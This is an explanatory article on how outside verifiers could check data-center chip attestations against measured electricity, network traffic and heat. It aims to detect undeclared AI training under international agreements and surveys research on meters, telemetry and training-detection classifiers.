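# Checking chip attestations against the power, network traffic and heat of data centers

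## What is being compared, and why signed chip reports need an outside check

Verification of AI computing means checking from outside what work a data center has done. Governments would need it if they agreed to limit the training of powerful AI systems, because each would have a motive to continue in secret while the others stopped. One method under study compares two kinds of evidence. The first is attestations, which are cryptographically signed reports that the data center's chips produce about their identity, firmware and settings. The second is measurements of the building's electricity use, network traffic and heat, taken by instruments outside the operator's control. If the operator has told the truth about the work, the measurements should roughly match those expected from the reports.

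Suppose an operator declares that a cluster of chips only serves a chatbot. The attestations are consistent with this, since the expected chips are present and run approved firmware. Over a week, though, the electricity meter reads 5% higher than the declared work should require. At a site that draws 100 megawatts, the surplus is 5 megawatts. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) assumes about 1.1 kilowatts for one AI chip at full load with its overhead, so the surplus could run about 4,500 extra chips. That is close to the 5,000 chips that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives as an example of a modest stock that could join others elsewhere in a large training run.

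Even so, the verifier (the outside party that checks the operator's claims) cannot yet conclude that anyone is training in secret, because the same work can use different amounts of energy even when the operator is honest. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports that the same type of multiplication, run on an NVIDIA A100 chip in one number format, used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per operation, depending mostly on the values being multiplied. An idle A100 drew between 62.9 and 96.2 watts, depending on what it had just been doing. So the verifier can say only that the declaration, the prediction or the meter is off, and by how much. Whether 5% is alarming depends on how much readings vary between honest weeks. The operator would need to explain a 5% surplus if honest readings at this site stay within 1% of the prediction, but the surplus would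 mean very little if they vary by 10%. Even a perfect match would not clear the operator, who could run the chatbot on unusually little energy and use the savings for something else.

### Operations, training and energy

AI chips of this kind, called accelerators, do arithmetic in bulk. Their work is usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of numbers that can have a fractional part. An A100 has a published peak of 312 trillion such operations per second in a 16-bit format. For a time, a US executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Ten thousand A100s running at their peak rate would need about a year to reach that total, which is why proposals for international agreements tend to concern thousands of chips working for months.

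Using a finished AI model is called inference. In a forward pass, the accelerator runs an input through the model's layers to produce an output, such as the next piece of a chatbot's reply. Serving a chatbot requires only forward passes. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each of the model's internal numbers, called weights, contributed to the error in the output, and an optimizer update, which changes the weights to reduce that error. The update is a convenient marker of training, and *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) counts a five-second stretch of recording as training only if it contains at least one complete optimizer step.

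In a large run, the accelerators must also pool their corrections to the weights, called gradients, before each update. They all compute at the same time, then exchange data, and repeat this cycle about once a second. Power draw rises while they compute and falls while they exchange data.

Power, in watts, is the rate at which a machine uses energy. Energy, in joules, is the total over a period; one watt for one second is one joule. Every operation uses some energy, so a week's total limits how much computing can have happened that week, while the rise and fall of power from second to second gives information about the type of work. An operator can interfere with the two measurements separately. A large battery between the meter and the chips could smooth out the power swings of training, but the meter would still record all the energy eventually, provided that every supply to the building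 has a meter.

### What a signature leaves open

A valid signature lets the verifier confirm which key signed a report and that nobody altered the report afterwards. Chips that the operator never declared don't sign reports, so the operator could submit complete and truthful attestations from the declared chips and still have a locked room full of undeclared ones.

The operator also has physical possession of the chips, perhaps for years, and may be a state with excellent engineers. Scher and Thiergart point out that if a chip signs statements about its own location, anyone who extracts its private key can forge them. Telemetry, meaning the readings a chip takes of its own power, clock speed or memory use, has a similar weakness because it comes from silicon under the operator's control. Kimpson and colleagues note that the tamper-resistant reading paths and attested monitoring firmware that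 trustworthy telemetry would need do not yet exist. Cryptographic proofs that a given training run took place need the operator's cooperation, so they are little help in detecting a run the operator wants to hide.

Chip reports can still be useful. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) judge that on-chip features could eventually give the smallest margins of error of any technical method, though they also warn of untrusted suppliers and of insecure chips that might need replacing. A meter clamped to a power cable has nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Engineers could add it to existing buildings, and its readings reach the verifier without passing through anything the operator built, but it measures only one coarse quantity, power.

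To interpret the meter readings, a verifier also needs the chip reports or another trustworthy source of the same facts. In the A100 measurements, the number format alone changed the energy per operation by a factor of 13.5. A verifier who knew only the number of operations would therefore have to accept almost any electricity reading as honest, but reliable information about the format would allow a much narrower prediction.

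### Predict, measure, compare

The check begins with the operator's declaration, a statement of which work ran, on which chips and when. From this and the attestations the verifier predicts a physical quantity. For electricity the simplest prediction is

predicted energy = declared operations × energy per operation + overhead,

where overhead covers idle draw, cooling and the like. The residual is the measured energy minus the predicted energy. In the opening case it is 5% of the prediction.

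Since nobody knows the energy per operation exactly, the verifier has to work with a range. Kimpson and colleagues calculate the most energy an honest operator could have used by multiplying the declared operations by the highest plausible energy per operation, then adding the highest plausible overhead. They raise an alarm only if the measured energy exceeds that amount, because extra work can only add energy. The test also assumes that the declared work really happened, a large assumption that they state openly. An operator who declares a million chatbot conversations, serves half of them and trains with the energy left over could produce a total that looks ordinary. To catch that, the verifier needs evidence besides the electricity total. It could use re-execution, which means running a sample of the declared work again on trusted hardware and comparing the results, or it could examine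 the pattern of the power draw. Kimpson and colleagues simulate this kind of substitution, with a training run taking the place of the declared inference.

Every such test can flag an operator who ran only declared work (a false alarm) or pass one who hid training (a missed detection). Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. Even a test that wrongly flags only 1% of honest five-minute observations would produce about three false alarms a day at an honest site, because a day contains 288 observations. If each alarm led to an inspection, the operator would soon have reason to complain, and the inspectors might start ignoring alarms.

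Network traffic and heat allow the same comparison. Accelerators that train one model together have to exchange gradients, which take far more bandwidth than the text of a chatbot's replies. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting this bandwidth physically, with fast links inside groups of, for example, 128 chips and only a low-bandwidth connection from each group to the outside. Nearly all the electricity that enters a data center leaves it as heat, so the heat removed by the cooling system gives a second estimate of the energy used.

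### Which question the residual answers

A mismatch might mean that there are undeclared chips, that the declared chips did more computing than the operator admits, or that they did a different kind of computing. These call for different evidence. The 5% surplus alone cannot separate the first two, because the building's meter measures total energy, whether declared or undeclared chips used it. Counting the chips would help, and Scher and Thiergart point out that inspectors and security cameras could do this without any new technology. Meters at known sites don't help find a secret site elsewhere, and Baker and colleagues treat finding hidden data centers as a separate task from accounting for the known ones.

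The amount of computing matters most when an agreement allows some training up to a limit. The verifier then wants a ceiling on undeclared operations, and total energy use is the natural measurement because it limits how much computing could have been done. The usefulness of this ceiling depends largely on how tight it is. Kimpson and colleagues express this as the hidden-compute bound (β), the hidden operations that an energy reading cannot rule out, as a fraction of the operations the machine could perform.

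The kind of computing matters most when a rule bans all training, as in the chatbot example. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, calls checks of such a rule inference-only verification. She contrasts them with training verification, which is arguably harder but would let some training continue, and cautions against staking most of the field's effort on inference-only checks. The timing of the power draw is useful for checking a ban on training. Synchronized training has a regular cycle of about one second, whereas a chatbot service reshuffles its batch of requests at every step and so has no steady cycle. A regular cycle is still only circumstantial evidence of training. Kimpson and colleagues stress that their detector responds to a regular cycle, so other machinery with a similar cycle would set it off. The verifier can also record what permitted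 work looks like and flag whatever departs from it. Kimpson argues that this is harder to evade, because hidden training would have to resemble the declared work rather than just avoid looking like training.

### From proposals to laboratory tests

The idea grew out of proposals to regulate AI through its computing hardware. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips log traces of their activity for later analysis and that a verifier re-run parts of the declared training. In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart described such re-running as part of what they call compute accounting. The data center keeps a registry of what its chips did, the verifier checks the registry, and the operator then tries to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. They thought it would probably be difficult to classify work from its power consumption when the adversary is a determined state,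 though perhaps feasible if the verifier had temporary access to the code and could collect correctly labeled examples.

In 2025, Baker and colleagues gave outside instruments a larger role. They list six layers of verification, each of which could in principle check compliance on its own: security features in the chips, network taps, analog sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. A network tap is a device that copies or fingerprints data passing through a cable. In the analog-sensor layer, the verifier first tests whether the declared computations are accurate, for instance by reproducing some of them, and then whether they add up to the total implied by the sensor readings. Baker and colleagues describe the prediction step and the design of the sensors as still open research problems.

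In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues reached a similar view of the timetable. They judged that rules on data center computation could not be verified if implemented at once, but could be after five years of serious effort. They deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, such as that developers could split training across many small sites at little cost.

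By December 2026 researchers had built parts of this in the laboratory. Kimpson clamped a current probe to the supply of a single NVIDIA H200 accelerator and recorded 23.4 hours of idling, inference and training, enough to test a monitor that detected hidden training on that chip. In the A100 study, Kimpson and colleagues took their energy readings from the counter inside the chip, which is fine for calibration in a cooperative laboratory, but a real verifier could not rely on it. The evidence for whole buildings comes from simulation. Kimpson and colleagues generated their power traces from a mathematical model, and they say that claims about what reaches an outside sensor remain predictions until someone measures at the chips and at an external meter simultaneously.

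Work on network taps is at a similar stage. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes taps as the default way to capture evidence, with random samples drawn from records the operator has already committed to. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* calls for demonstrations and pilots, beginning with an inference-only retrofit. Interest has grown, and a May 2026 workshop on verifying AI development drew more than 100 researchers and engineers, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a recap by its co-host FAR.AI. But in August, *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) still described the people building the technology as a small group of engineers.

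No pilot in a working data center appears to have been publicly announced by early December 2026. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, concludes in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a treaty signed today to pause training would probably mean switching data centers off and relying on inspectors and satellites, and that tools of this kind would allow the data centers to be switched back on.

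## Collecting workload declarations and signed chip reports

The verifier's prediction depends mostly on the operator's declaration, and the chips' attestations confirm only a few of the declared facts. NVIDIA's data center graphics processing units (GPUs) can already sign such reports. NVIDIA offers the reports mainly to customers who want to process private data on other people's machines, and says they are meant to prove that a GPU is genuine and runs authentic firmware. An inspector can learn much less from them about what the GPU has been doing.

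### What a GPU signs

The verifier first sends the GPU a nonce, a random number used only once. The GPU computes hashes (short fingerprints that change if the data change) of its firmware and settings, adds the nonce and signs the resulting report. The verifier checks the signature against a chain of certificates leading back to NVIDIA, then compares the hashes with reference values that NVIDIA publishes. Because the signed report contains the nonce, the operator can't pass off an old report as a new one.

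*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes the key and firmware protections that support the signature. The manufacturer fuses the key into each GPU, and a protected part of the chip uses it to establish the GPU's identity. At startup the GPU loads only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, and the hardware then prevents any change to that firmware until the next reset.

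NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists everything a verifier can learn from the report. Version 3.0 has 31 entries for each GPU, and most of them record whether the check itself worked, for instance whether a certificate has expired. The others are facts about the chip:

- its hardware model and unique identifier
- the versions of its driver and its vBIOS, the firmware that starts it
- whether the measured firmware matches the reference values
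- whether secure boot is on and whether debugging features are enabled
- optionally, its physical connections to the switches that link it to other GPUs

No entry gives the program that ran, the number of operations or the energy used.

Even the driver entry covers less than its name suggests. The driver is the software the host computer uses to control the GPU. In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user reported loading a modified driver and still passing the check. The reply explained that the GPU signs its vBIOS, its fuses and the firmware that the driver loads onto it, but that NVIDIA's attestation does not directly check the driver on the host. Telemetry reaches the operator's software through that same driver, so passing the check does not show that the telemetry is unaltered.

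A GPU that no one has tampered with can also fail attestation. On some Hopper chips, such as the H100, a repair that permanently disables faulty memory channels changes the measurements, and NVIDIA warns that older drivers then report a mismatch. An inspector would want the repair log before treating a failed report as evidence of tampering.

### Finding out which program ran

The host's main processor, or CPU, can fill part of the gap. Some Intel and AMD processors can run a confidential virtual machine, a software environment whose memory the processor encrypts to keep the operator out. The processor hashes each piece of software as it loads and signs a report of the result. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, points out that this report proves only what software was loaded at launch, so somebody still has to examine the source code to know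 what the software can do. The hash is very informative if the program can only serve one particular model, but a general-purpose Python environment would have the same hash whether it later served a chatbot or trained a new model.

The verifier also needs to know that the attested CPU and GPUs belong to the same job. *TDX+C-GPU EAR profile* (Kostal, 2026) is a draft format for a combined CPU and GPU attestation result in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Intel already offers a combined result, but its service forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA for checking, so a government that distrusts NVIDIA would still have to rely on NVIDIA's check.

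Confidential-computing mode seems to slow chips only slightly, since NVIDIA measured minimal loss of throughput when it served a large language model in this mode. The mode removes one source of information, because its firewalls block developer tools such as Nsight Systems, according to NVIDIA's operations guide. Network cards and some switches can also sign reports, according to NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*. In *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Aarne calls the existing technologies a patchwork. He would like to extend them to cover a whole data center, but argues that an agreement can't really require this until precise standards exist.

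### What the operator has to declare

The operator has to supply everything else, in records that each cover one group of chips for one period. The invented record below is for a server with eight A100s running a chatbot for an hour. A token is a word or part of a word, and the batch size is the number of requests that the chips process together.

| Field | Declared value |
|---|---|
| Chips | 8 NVIDIA A100 (80 GB), with their eight unique identifiers |
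| Time interval | 3 December 2026, 14:00–15:00 UTC |
| Type of work | Inference, no weight updates |
| Program and model | Hashes of the serving program and the weights; 70 billion weights, all used for every token |
| Number format | 16-bit floating point |
| Batch size | Up to 128 requests |
| Requests | 8,000, each with 1,024 tokens in and 1,024 out |
| Operations | 2.3 × 10<sup>18</sup> |
| Clock speed | At most 1,410 MHz |
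| Idle periods | 14:20–14:26, model left in memory, directly after full load |

The operation count follows from other entries. A forward pass needs roughly two operations per weight for each token, one multiplication and one addition, so the total is

2 × 70 billion × 8,000 × 2,048 ≈ 2.3 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations.

This shortcut leaves out attention, the step in which the model relates each token to earlier ones. Attention takes more computation as conversations get longer, so a real declaration would need a count based on the model's exact design. That count would also have to include redundant operations. Kimpson and colleagues count every operation the chip executes, whether or not the model's mathematics requires it, because each one uses energy.

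The verifier can already test the record for consistency. At the A100's 16-bit peak of 312 trillion operations per second, eight chips could perform about 9.0 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations in an hour, and the declared work is roughly a quarter of that. If the operator had declared ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which has a peak of 19.5 trillion, the same work would have taken more than four hours, so the record would be false. In an 8-bit format, with a peak of 624 trillion, it would fill about an eighth of the hour and leave more of the machine free for other uses. The type of work also matters. Training on the same tokens would take about three times as many operations, because a backward pass needs twice as many as a forward pass.

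Batch size affects the energy per operation. A chip that serves only a few requests at a time has to fetch the model's weights from memory but does little arithmetic with them. Kimpson and colleagues found that the location of the data changed energy use by only 4% in a calculation dominated by arithmetic, but they expect a substantially different figure when memory access dominates. The record of an idle period has to include the work that preceded it, because that work affects an A100's idle draw. In their tests, the draw fell by about 20 watts over five consecutive readings after heavy work.

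The operator should also have to submit each record before seeing the verifier's meter readings. Otherwise it could adjust the reported number of requests until the prediction matches the readings. A GPU attestation would confirm only the first line of this record, which gives the chips' model and identifiers.

### Why telemetry is easier to forge

Telemetry appears to offer much of the missing information, but the operator could falsify it. Software on the host can read an NVIDIA GPU's power draw, clock speed and memory use through a library called NVML. NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing definitions* show that the same library also handles attestation reports, but a power reading has no signature. The operator's software could change a reading of 380 watts to 150 without leaving a trace, or replay readings from a day of permitted work.

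Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) note in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that even the H100 has no sealed log of its use, and that anyone with full control of the host can reset, forge or suppress the counters. They tested a substitute that needs no trusted counters. The verifier sends the GPU computing puzzles at random times and measures how long the answers take, since a GPU busy with other work responds more slowly. Different puzzles exercise the chip's arithmetic units and its memory. Monfared and colleagues regard the results as heuristic indicators and don't claim that the method fully resists cheating. A slow answer suggests that a chip is busy but doesn't show what it is doing. The puzzles also use considerable power, which the verifier would have to add to the energy prediction.

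### What attested telemetry would require

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes what a trustworthy system would need. The monitor must read the counters along a path that the operator can't tamper with, for example from a protected area at the boundary of the GPU's firmware. A key rooted in the hardware must sign the readings together with a nonce, so that the operator can't substitute or replay them. The verifier also needs an attestation of the monitoring program itself, because the operator could otherwise install a version that labels everything as inference.

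Counting operations on the chip would be more useful still, but it is further off. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates it as technically plausible but lacking a working prototype. The H100 has counters for operations and memory accesses, but NVIDIA designed them for debugging, and software can access them through the firmware. Alternatively, a separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure could monitor all instructions and data going to and from the AI chip. Another option is to spread about 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, which would take up less than 1% of an H100's area. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such features, and that wide enough deployment would take another four years.

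No product appears to offer attested telemetry as of early December 2026. The closest is NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring service for owners and users of its data center GPUs. A program on each host streams power, temperature and utilization readings to NVIDIA's cloud. Separately, the service checks signed evidence of each GPU's integrity once a day or on demand, though only for the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. The host program's manual, NVIDIA's *Usage*, describes no GPU signature on the readings. It says that the program authenticates its uploads with a token stored on the host, and that an administrator can stop the program like any other service. This is reasonable for a company looking for overheating chips, which has no motive to falsify its own readings. However, a casual reader of the dashboard might assume that signed evidence supports the telemetry too, because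 NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* shows the telemetry and the integrity result under different tabs of the same dashboard.

### How well honest telemetry reveals training

Rahman and Tajdari also tested how much a verifier could learn if the readings were genuine. They recorded nine counters once a second: GPU utilization, memory utilization, memory used, power draw, temperature, processor and memory clock speeds, and data traffic in each direction between the GPU and host. They made 1,404 runs on nine GPU models from four generations, ranging from a laptop card to the B200. Of these, 867 were training runs, 421 of which they tried to disguise. Another 352 were inference, and 185 were idle periods or other work such as scientific simulation and cryptocurrency mining.

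They divided the recordings into 30-second windows and calculated 166 features of each, such as the average power and how regularly it rose and fell. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, then classified each window as training or not. It was right 98.2% of the time overall. When they trained it on eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth, it was always more than 99% accurate. Features that describe change over time were important. In a separate test on an H100, 35% of 286 non-training setups had a ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic within the range typical of training.

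The classifier wrongly flagged 3.06% of the work that was not training. With a verdict every 30 seconds, a chip that did no training would produce about 88 false flags a day. The verifier could raise the threshold or wait for a persistent pattern, but waiting may not help much if the errors come mostly from a few types of permitted work that some operators run all day.

In each of five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari devised new ways to disguise training from the current classifier, then retrained the classifier on the results. This produced 20 families of disguise. Some changed how heavily the chip was used or how much memory the training took up. Others imitated different programs, mixed training with inference or divided the training among several GPUs. The original classifier, which was trained only on undisguised work, did poorly and missed one family entirely. After retraining, it detected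 every family included in its training data.

A real operator would presumably invent something new, so Rahman and Tajdari also tested the classifier on each family after leaving that family out of its training data. Detection averaged 92.2%, with large differences between families:

| Disguise the classifier had not seen | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Training spread over several GPUs (four families) | 99.6–100% |
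| Training diluted with inference | 87% |
| Training at low utilization | 59% |
| Full-model training, designed with access to an earlier classifier | 87% |
| LoRA training, designed with the same access | 43% |

LoRA adjusts an existing model by training a small set of added weights, which takes relatively little compute. Missing it more than half the time would be serious under a ban on all training, but less so under an agreement that limits only very large runs, which need many GPUs. The nearly perfect results for several GPUs are therefore encouraging, although the largest server in the study had eight. Disguising training can also leave little of the machine for the training itself. One family of disguises mixed each unit of training with up to 20 units of inference, which Rahman and Tajdari argue would be uneconomic for the largest models.

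Their disguises all used PyTorch, a standard programming framework, so an operator who writes custom low-level GPU code might disguise the work better. The permitted work did not include a service answering many users at once, so the false-alarm rate for a busy chatbot is still unknown. An operator under a training ban would most often declare this kind of service.

All of these results depend on hardware that prevents the operator from switching off the polling, altering the counter values, or feeding synthetic readings to the monitor. A cloud company monitoring its customers already has some of this protection, because customers control neither the host's operating system nor the hardware. Under a treaty, the operator is the one being monitored and controls both, so the protection would have to come from chips that nobody makes yet.

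A smaller experiment in the same study shows why an outside meter is useful even alongside good telemetry. Rahman and Tajdari plugged a desktop computer into a metered socket and compared the socket's power readings with the GPU's own for 49 workloads. The rest of the computer used 68–80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific work, but 180–230 watts under four of the disguises, because the evasion kept the CPU busy. The socket meter recorded this extra power, which the GPU's counters did not measure.

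### What the attested fields add to the comparison

| Attested field | Use in the comparison |
|---|---|
| Unique identifier | Links a declared record to one chip and prevents the operator from counting the same chip twice |
| Hardware model | Gives the peak rate and shows which measurements of energy per operation apply |
| Firmware versions and match | Let the verifier calibrate on its own chip with the same firmware |
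| Secure boot and debug status | Give some assurance that the chip will behave like the calibrated one |
| Nonce | Shows that the chip answered after a challenge sent at a known time |
| Connections to switches (optional) | Help predict which chips can exchange data directly |
| Program hash, from the CPU | Identifies the software to use in re-execution |

The most valuable additions would be the number format, which has the largest effect on energy per operation, and the clock speed, which would tighten the energy check by limiting how little energy hidden operations could use. NVIDIA's attestation covers neither. Kimpson and colleagues assume that the verifier can confirm the format by other means, such as re-execution.

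## Measuring electricity and predicting it from declared work

Attestations leave out how much work a chip did, but the verifier can estimate it by putting its own meter on the electricity supply. The accuracy of the estimate depends on where the meter is and how well the verifier can predict the power the declared work would use.

### Where to put the meter

Electricity enters a data center through a few large feeds. It passes through distribution equipment to the racks, then to the power supplies in each server, and then to the chips. A meter close to the chips picks up less of the power used by other equipment, but a large site would need thousands of such meters.

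Kimpson's probe on the supply cable of a single H200 took about 200,000 readings a second, fast enough to follow very brief changes. The probe measures current but not voltage, and it doesn't respond to a constant current, so it can help identify the type of work but can't measure the energy used. Baker and colleagues say that measuring power precisely at this point in the circuit may require a redesigned server with an extra component between the power supply and each chip.

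A server is easier to meter. *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks* (2025) describes a calibrated laboratory meter attached to the four power supplies of a server with four H100s. The meter recorded power ten times a second, with an accuracy of 0.07% plus 0.04% of the measuring range. At the settings used, the error is roughly 9 watts, or 0.3%, for a server drawing 3,000 watts.

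Many racks already have power strips with built-in meters, though these belong to the operator and take readings less often. *Green500* (2026), an account of testing an H100 cluster for a ranking of energy-efficient supercomputers, compares power strips read once a second with separate meters read more than 5,000 times a second. The two sets of energy totals differed, partly because they covered different fans and network equipment and partly because the strips sampled slowly. The meters' clocks were also out of sync. The testers aligned them afterwards by matching small fluctuations in the frequency of the mains supply, which are the same on every cable. A verifier could use the same method to match its readings to the declared time intervals.

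A few standard electricity meters at the building feed may be enough. Meters for billing large customers commonly have an accuracy class of 0.2 or 0.5, which means they measure within 0.2% or 0.5% of the true value over their normal range. At a 100-megawatt site, an error of 0.2% is 200 kilowatts, enough to run about 180 chips at 1.1 kilowatts each. A 3% error in predicting the site's power from declared work would be enough to run about 2,700 chips, so a better meter would add little until the prediction improves.

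| Position | What the reading includes | Accuracy and sampling | Installation | Exposure to tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip supply cable | One chip | About 200,000 readings a second in the H200 test, current only | One sensor per chip, inside the server | High, because the sensor sits inside the operator's machine |
| Server | Chips, processors, memory, fans and power-supply losses | About 0.3% in the H100 example, 10 readings a second | One meter per server | High, because staff regularly work nearby |
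| Rack | Several servers and anything else on the same supply | One reading a second in the H100 cluster | Often built in, but the verifier would need its own | Moderate, with fewer meters to guard |
| Building feed | Everything, including cooling and lighting | Typically 0.2–0.5% for billing meters | A few meters | Low at the meter, but the operator could add another power source behind it |

A verifier would probably want meters at more than one level, such as the server and the building. The server readings, plus cooling and distribution losses, should add up to the building total. If they fall short, some equipment without a server meter is drawing power.

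### Checking for unmetered power

Even a perfect meter misses any power the operator draws from another source. Baker and colleagues recommend inspections for hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators, and suggest checking the readings against the site's electrical equipment, cooling equipment and heat output. An inspector could start with the wiring plan, follow every feed from the substation to the racks, and put a seal and a meter on each connection that could carry a significant load.

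Generators deserve particular attention because most data centers have them for power cuts, so finding one isn't suspicious. Supplying the 5-megawatt surplus from the opening example for a week would take 840 megawatt-hours. A diesel generator gets roughly 4 kilowatt-hours from a liter of fuel, so it would burn about 210,000 liters, or seven large tanker loads. Inspectors could notice deliveries on that scale. A gas turbine connected to a pipeline needs no deliveries, so it makes sense to meter generators' output as well as check fuel records.

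A battery can distort an hourly comparison by changing when energy passes through the building meter, though it can't keep energy off the meter permanently. A 50-megawatt-hour battery charged overnight could run those 5 megawatts of hidden chips for ten hours the next day. The verifier could correct for charging and discharging by putting a meter on the battery's own connection. It would also need to know how much energy the battery held when monitoring began, since that energy would not appear in any reading.

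The meters also need protection. Baker and colleagues propose securing them with tamper-evident packaging and cameras. They also propose taking readings very frequently or at random times, so that the operator can't slow the chips down just before a reading. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* treats seals as only one layer of defense. It assumes that cameras, sensors or guards must watch the equipment continuously, because it will probably not be possible soon to protect unguarded hardware from a highly capable state.

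### From declared operations to watts

For a single chip at any moment, the energy formula becomes

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead.

Kimpson and colleagues derive this from the standard formula for the power of a digital chip:

P = αCV²f + P<sub>static</sub>.

A chip computes by switching tiny circuits on and off. C is their total electrical capacitance, α is the fraction that switches in each clock cycle, V is the supply voltage and f is the clock frequency. P<sub>static</sub> is the power the chip draws without switching anything. If the chip completes N operations per cycle, it performs F = Nf operations per second. Replacing f with F/N gives

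P = rF + P<sub>0</sub>, where r = αCV²/N.

Here r is the energy per operation, and P<sub>0</sub> contains the static power and all other overhead. The data affect α, and the number format affects both C and N. The clock frequency has dropped out, so a faster clock doesn't by itself increase the energy per operation. But chips usually raise their voltage along with their clock frequency, and voltage enters the formula squared. Kimpson and colleagues estimate that normal voltage adjustments can change the energy per operation by a factor of about 1.5, although they could not control the clock to measure this.

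The verifier has to measure real work to put numbers into the formula. In *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation*, Enskat and Wiesner (2026) ran almost 3,000 single-chip training jobs on six GPU models and calculated each job's utilization, the share of the chip's peak rate spent on operations that the model requires. Power rose roughly linearly with utilization, by 4.49 watts per percentage point on the A100. One percentage point of the A100's 16-bit peak is 3.12 trillion operations per second, so the slope corresponds to about 1.44 picojoules per operation. That is within the range that Kimpson and colleagues found for 16-bit arithmetic with a different method.

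Suppose an agreement allows small training runs, and an operator declares one at 20% utilization on A100s. Each chip then performs 62.4 trillion operations per second, and the arithmetic should draw

1.44 × 10<sup>-12</sup> joules × 62.4 × 10<sup>12</sup> per second ≈ 90 watts.

Subtracting the power used for arithmetic from Enskat and Wiesner's average A100 readings leaves an overhead of about 184 watts, so the prediction is 274 watts per chip. This overhead is far above an A100's idle draw, because a chip running a program uses power for memory and control circuits even when it does little arithmetic.

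Now suppose the meter shows 300 watts, leaving a residual of 26 watts, or 9.5% above the prediction. When Enskat and Wiesner used one line for all A100 jobs, their predictions were off by 11% on average, so this residual would be unremarkable. When they used a separate line for each number format and batch size, the average error across the six GPU models fell to about 1%, or 3 watts in this example. With that accuracy, the operator would have to explain the 26 watts. But they calculated the 1% from the same runs they used to fit the lines, so errors on new jobs would probably be larger.

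The method works less well for chatbots, the case that matters most under a training ban. At a batch size of one, the A100 reached only 0.4% utilization in training but still drew 189 watts, compared with 307 watts at a batch size of 128, because it spent most of its time fetching data from memory. A single line fitted to all the results underestimated the power draw of data center GPUs in this situation by 70–120 watts. Generating a chatbot's reply one token at a time has the same bottleneck, and Enskat and Wiesner expect to need a measure of memory traffic to predict its power. Without that measure, an honest operator's chatbot could regularly draw more power than predicted and trigger alarms. The verifier could avoid this by running the declared serving program on its own chips at the declared batch sizes and measuring the power they draw.

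Redundant operations make the electricity used for training harder to predict. Many training programs repeat part of the forward pass because storing the earlier results would take too much memory, and Enskat and Wiesner's definition of utilization excludes the repeated operations. An operator could therefore attribute electricity use above the prediction to repetition. Baker and colleagues suggest capping the ratio of executed to required operations. Banning repetition altogether would be simplest to check, but they expect it to make training substantially less efficient.

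### Why an honest reading can miss the prediction

Chips of the same model can use different amounts of energy for the same job. When Kimpson and colleagues repeated their energy measurements on three more A100s, the results agreed to within 2–3%. Larger fleets seem to vary more, at least in speed. *PRISM* (2025) reports differences of 1.64–14.04% in the time that more than 20,000 NVIDIA GPUs took for matrix multiplication. *GEM* (2026) found that the time to generate a token varied by 1.44% among Amazon's Trainium chips and by 15.86% among NVIDIA L40s. A chip that takes 10% longer at the same wattage uses 10% more energy for the job.

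A verifier could correct for these differences by measuring each chip once, since the same chips were always the slowest in the *GEM* tests. Random differences also average out over a large site. If 10,000 chips each differ from the norm by about 3%, and the differences are independent, the site's total should be off by about 0.03%. Averaging won't remove an error that all the chips share, such as one caused by a cooling system that runs them hotter than the verifier's test chips.

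Conditions also change over time. In *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026), measurements on any one H100 or H200 varied by less than 5%. Meta noticed that its training speed rose and fell by 1–2% with the time of day, which Baker and colleagues cite as an effect of temperature. The *Green500* testers traced overheating in some of their H100s to faulty thermal pads. Lowering the H100s' power limit, a simple software setting, from 700 to 450 watts had a larger effect than any of these, cutting the energy for a standard benchmark by 20% and performance by 11%. The verifier would need to know the power limit to trust a prediction to within a few percent.

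Some of the error comes from the sensors used to calibrate the prediction. Many published measurements, including the A100 studies above, use the sensor built into the GPU. Yang and Adámek (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, tested more than 70 GPUs and found that the power reading on the A100 and H100 covers only 25% of the running time, so it misses changes in draw during the other 75%. According to *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (2026), this has led to energy totals that are too low. Built-in sensors also tend to return averages, and *PowerSensor3* (2025) notes that researchers often make their test programs artificially long to get enough readings. Kimpson and colleagues used the A100's separate energy counter, for which NVIDIA publishes no accuracy figure. They assumed 5%, which NVIDIA gives for the power readings of much older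 chips. A verifier should calibrate with the same type of external meter that it will use at the site.

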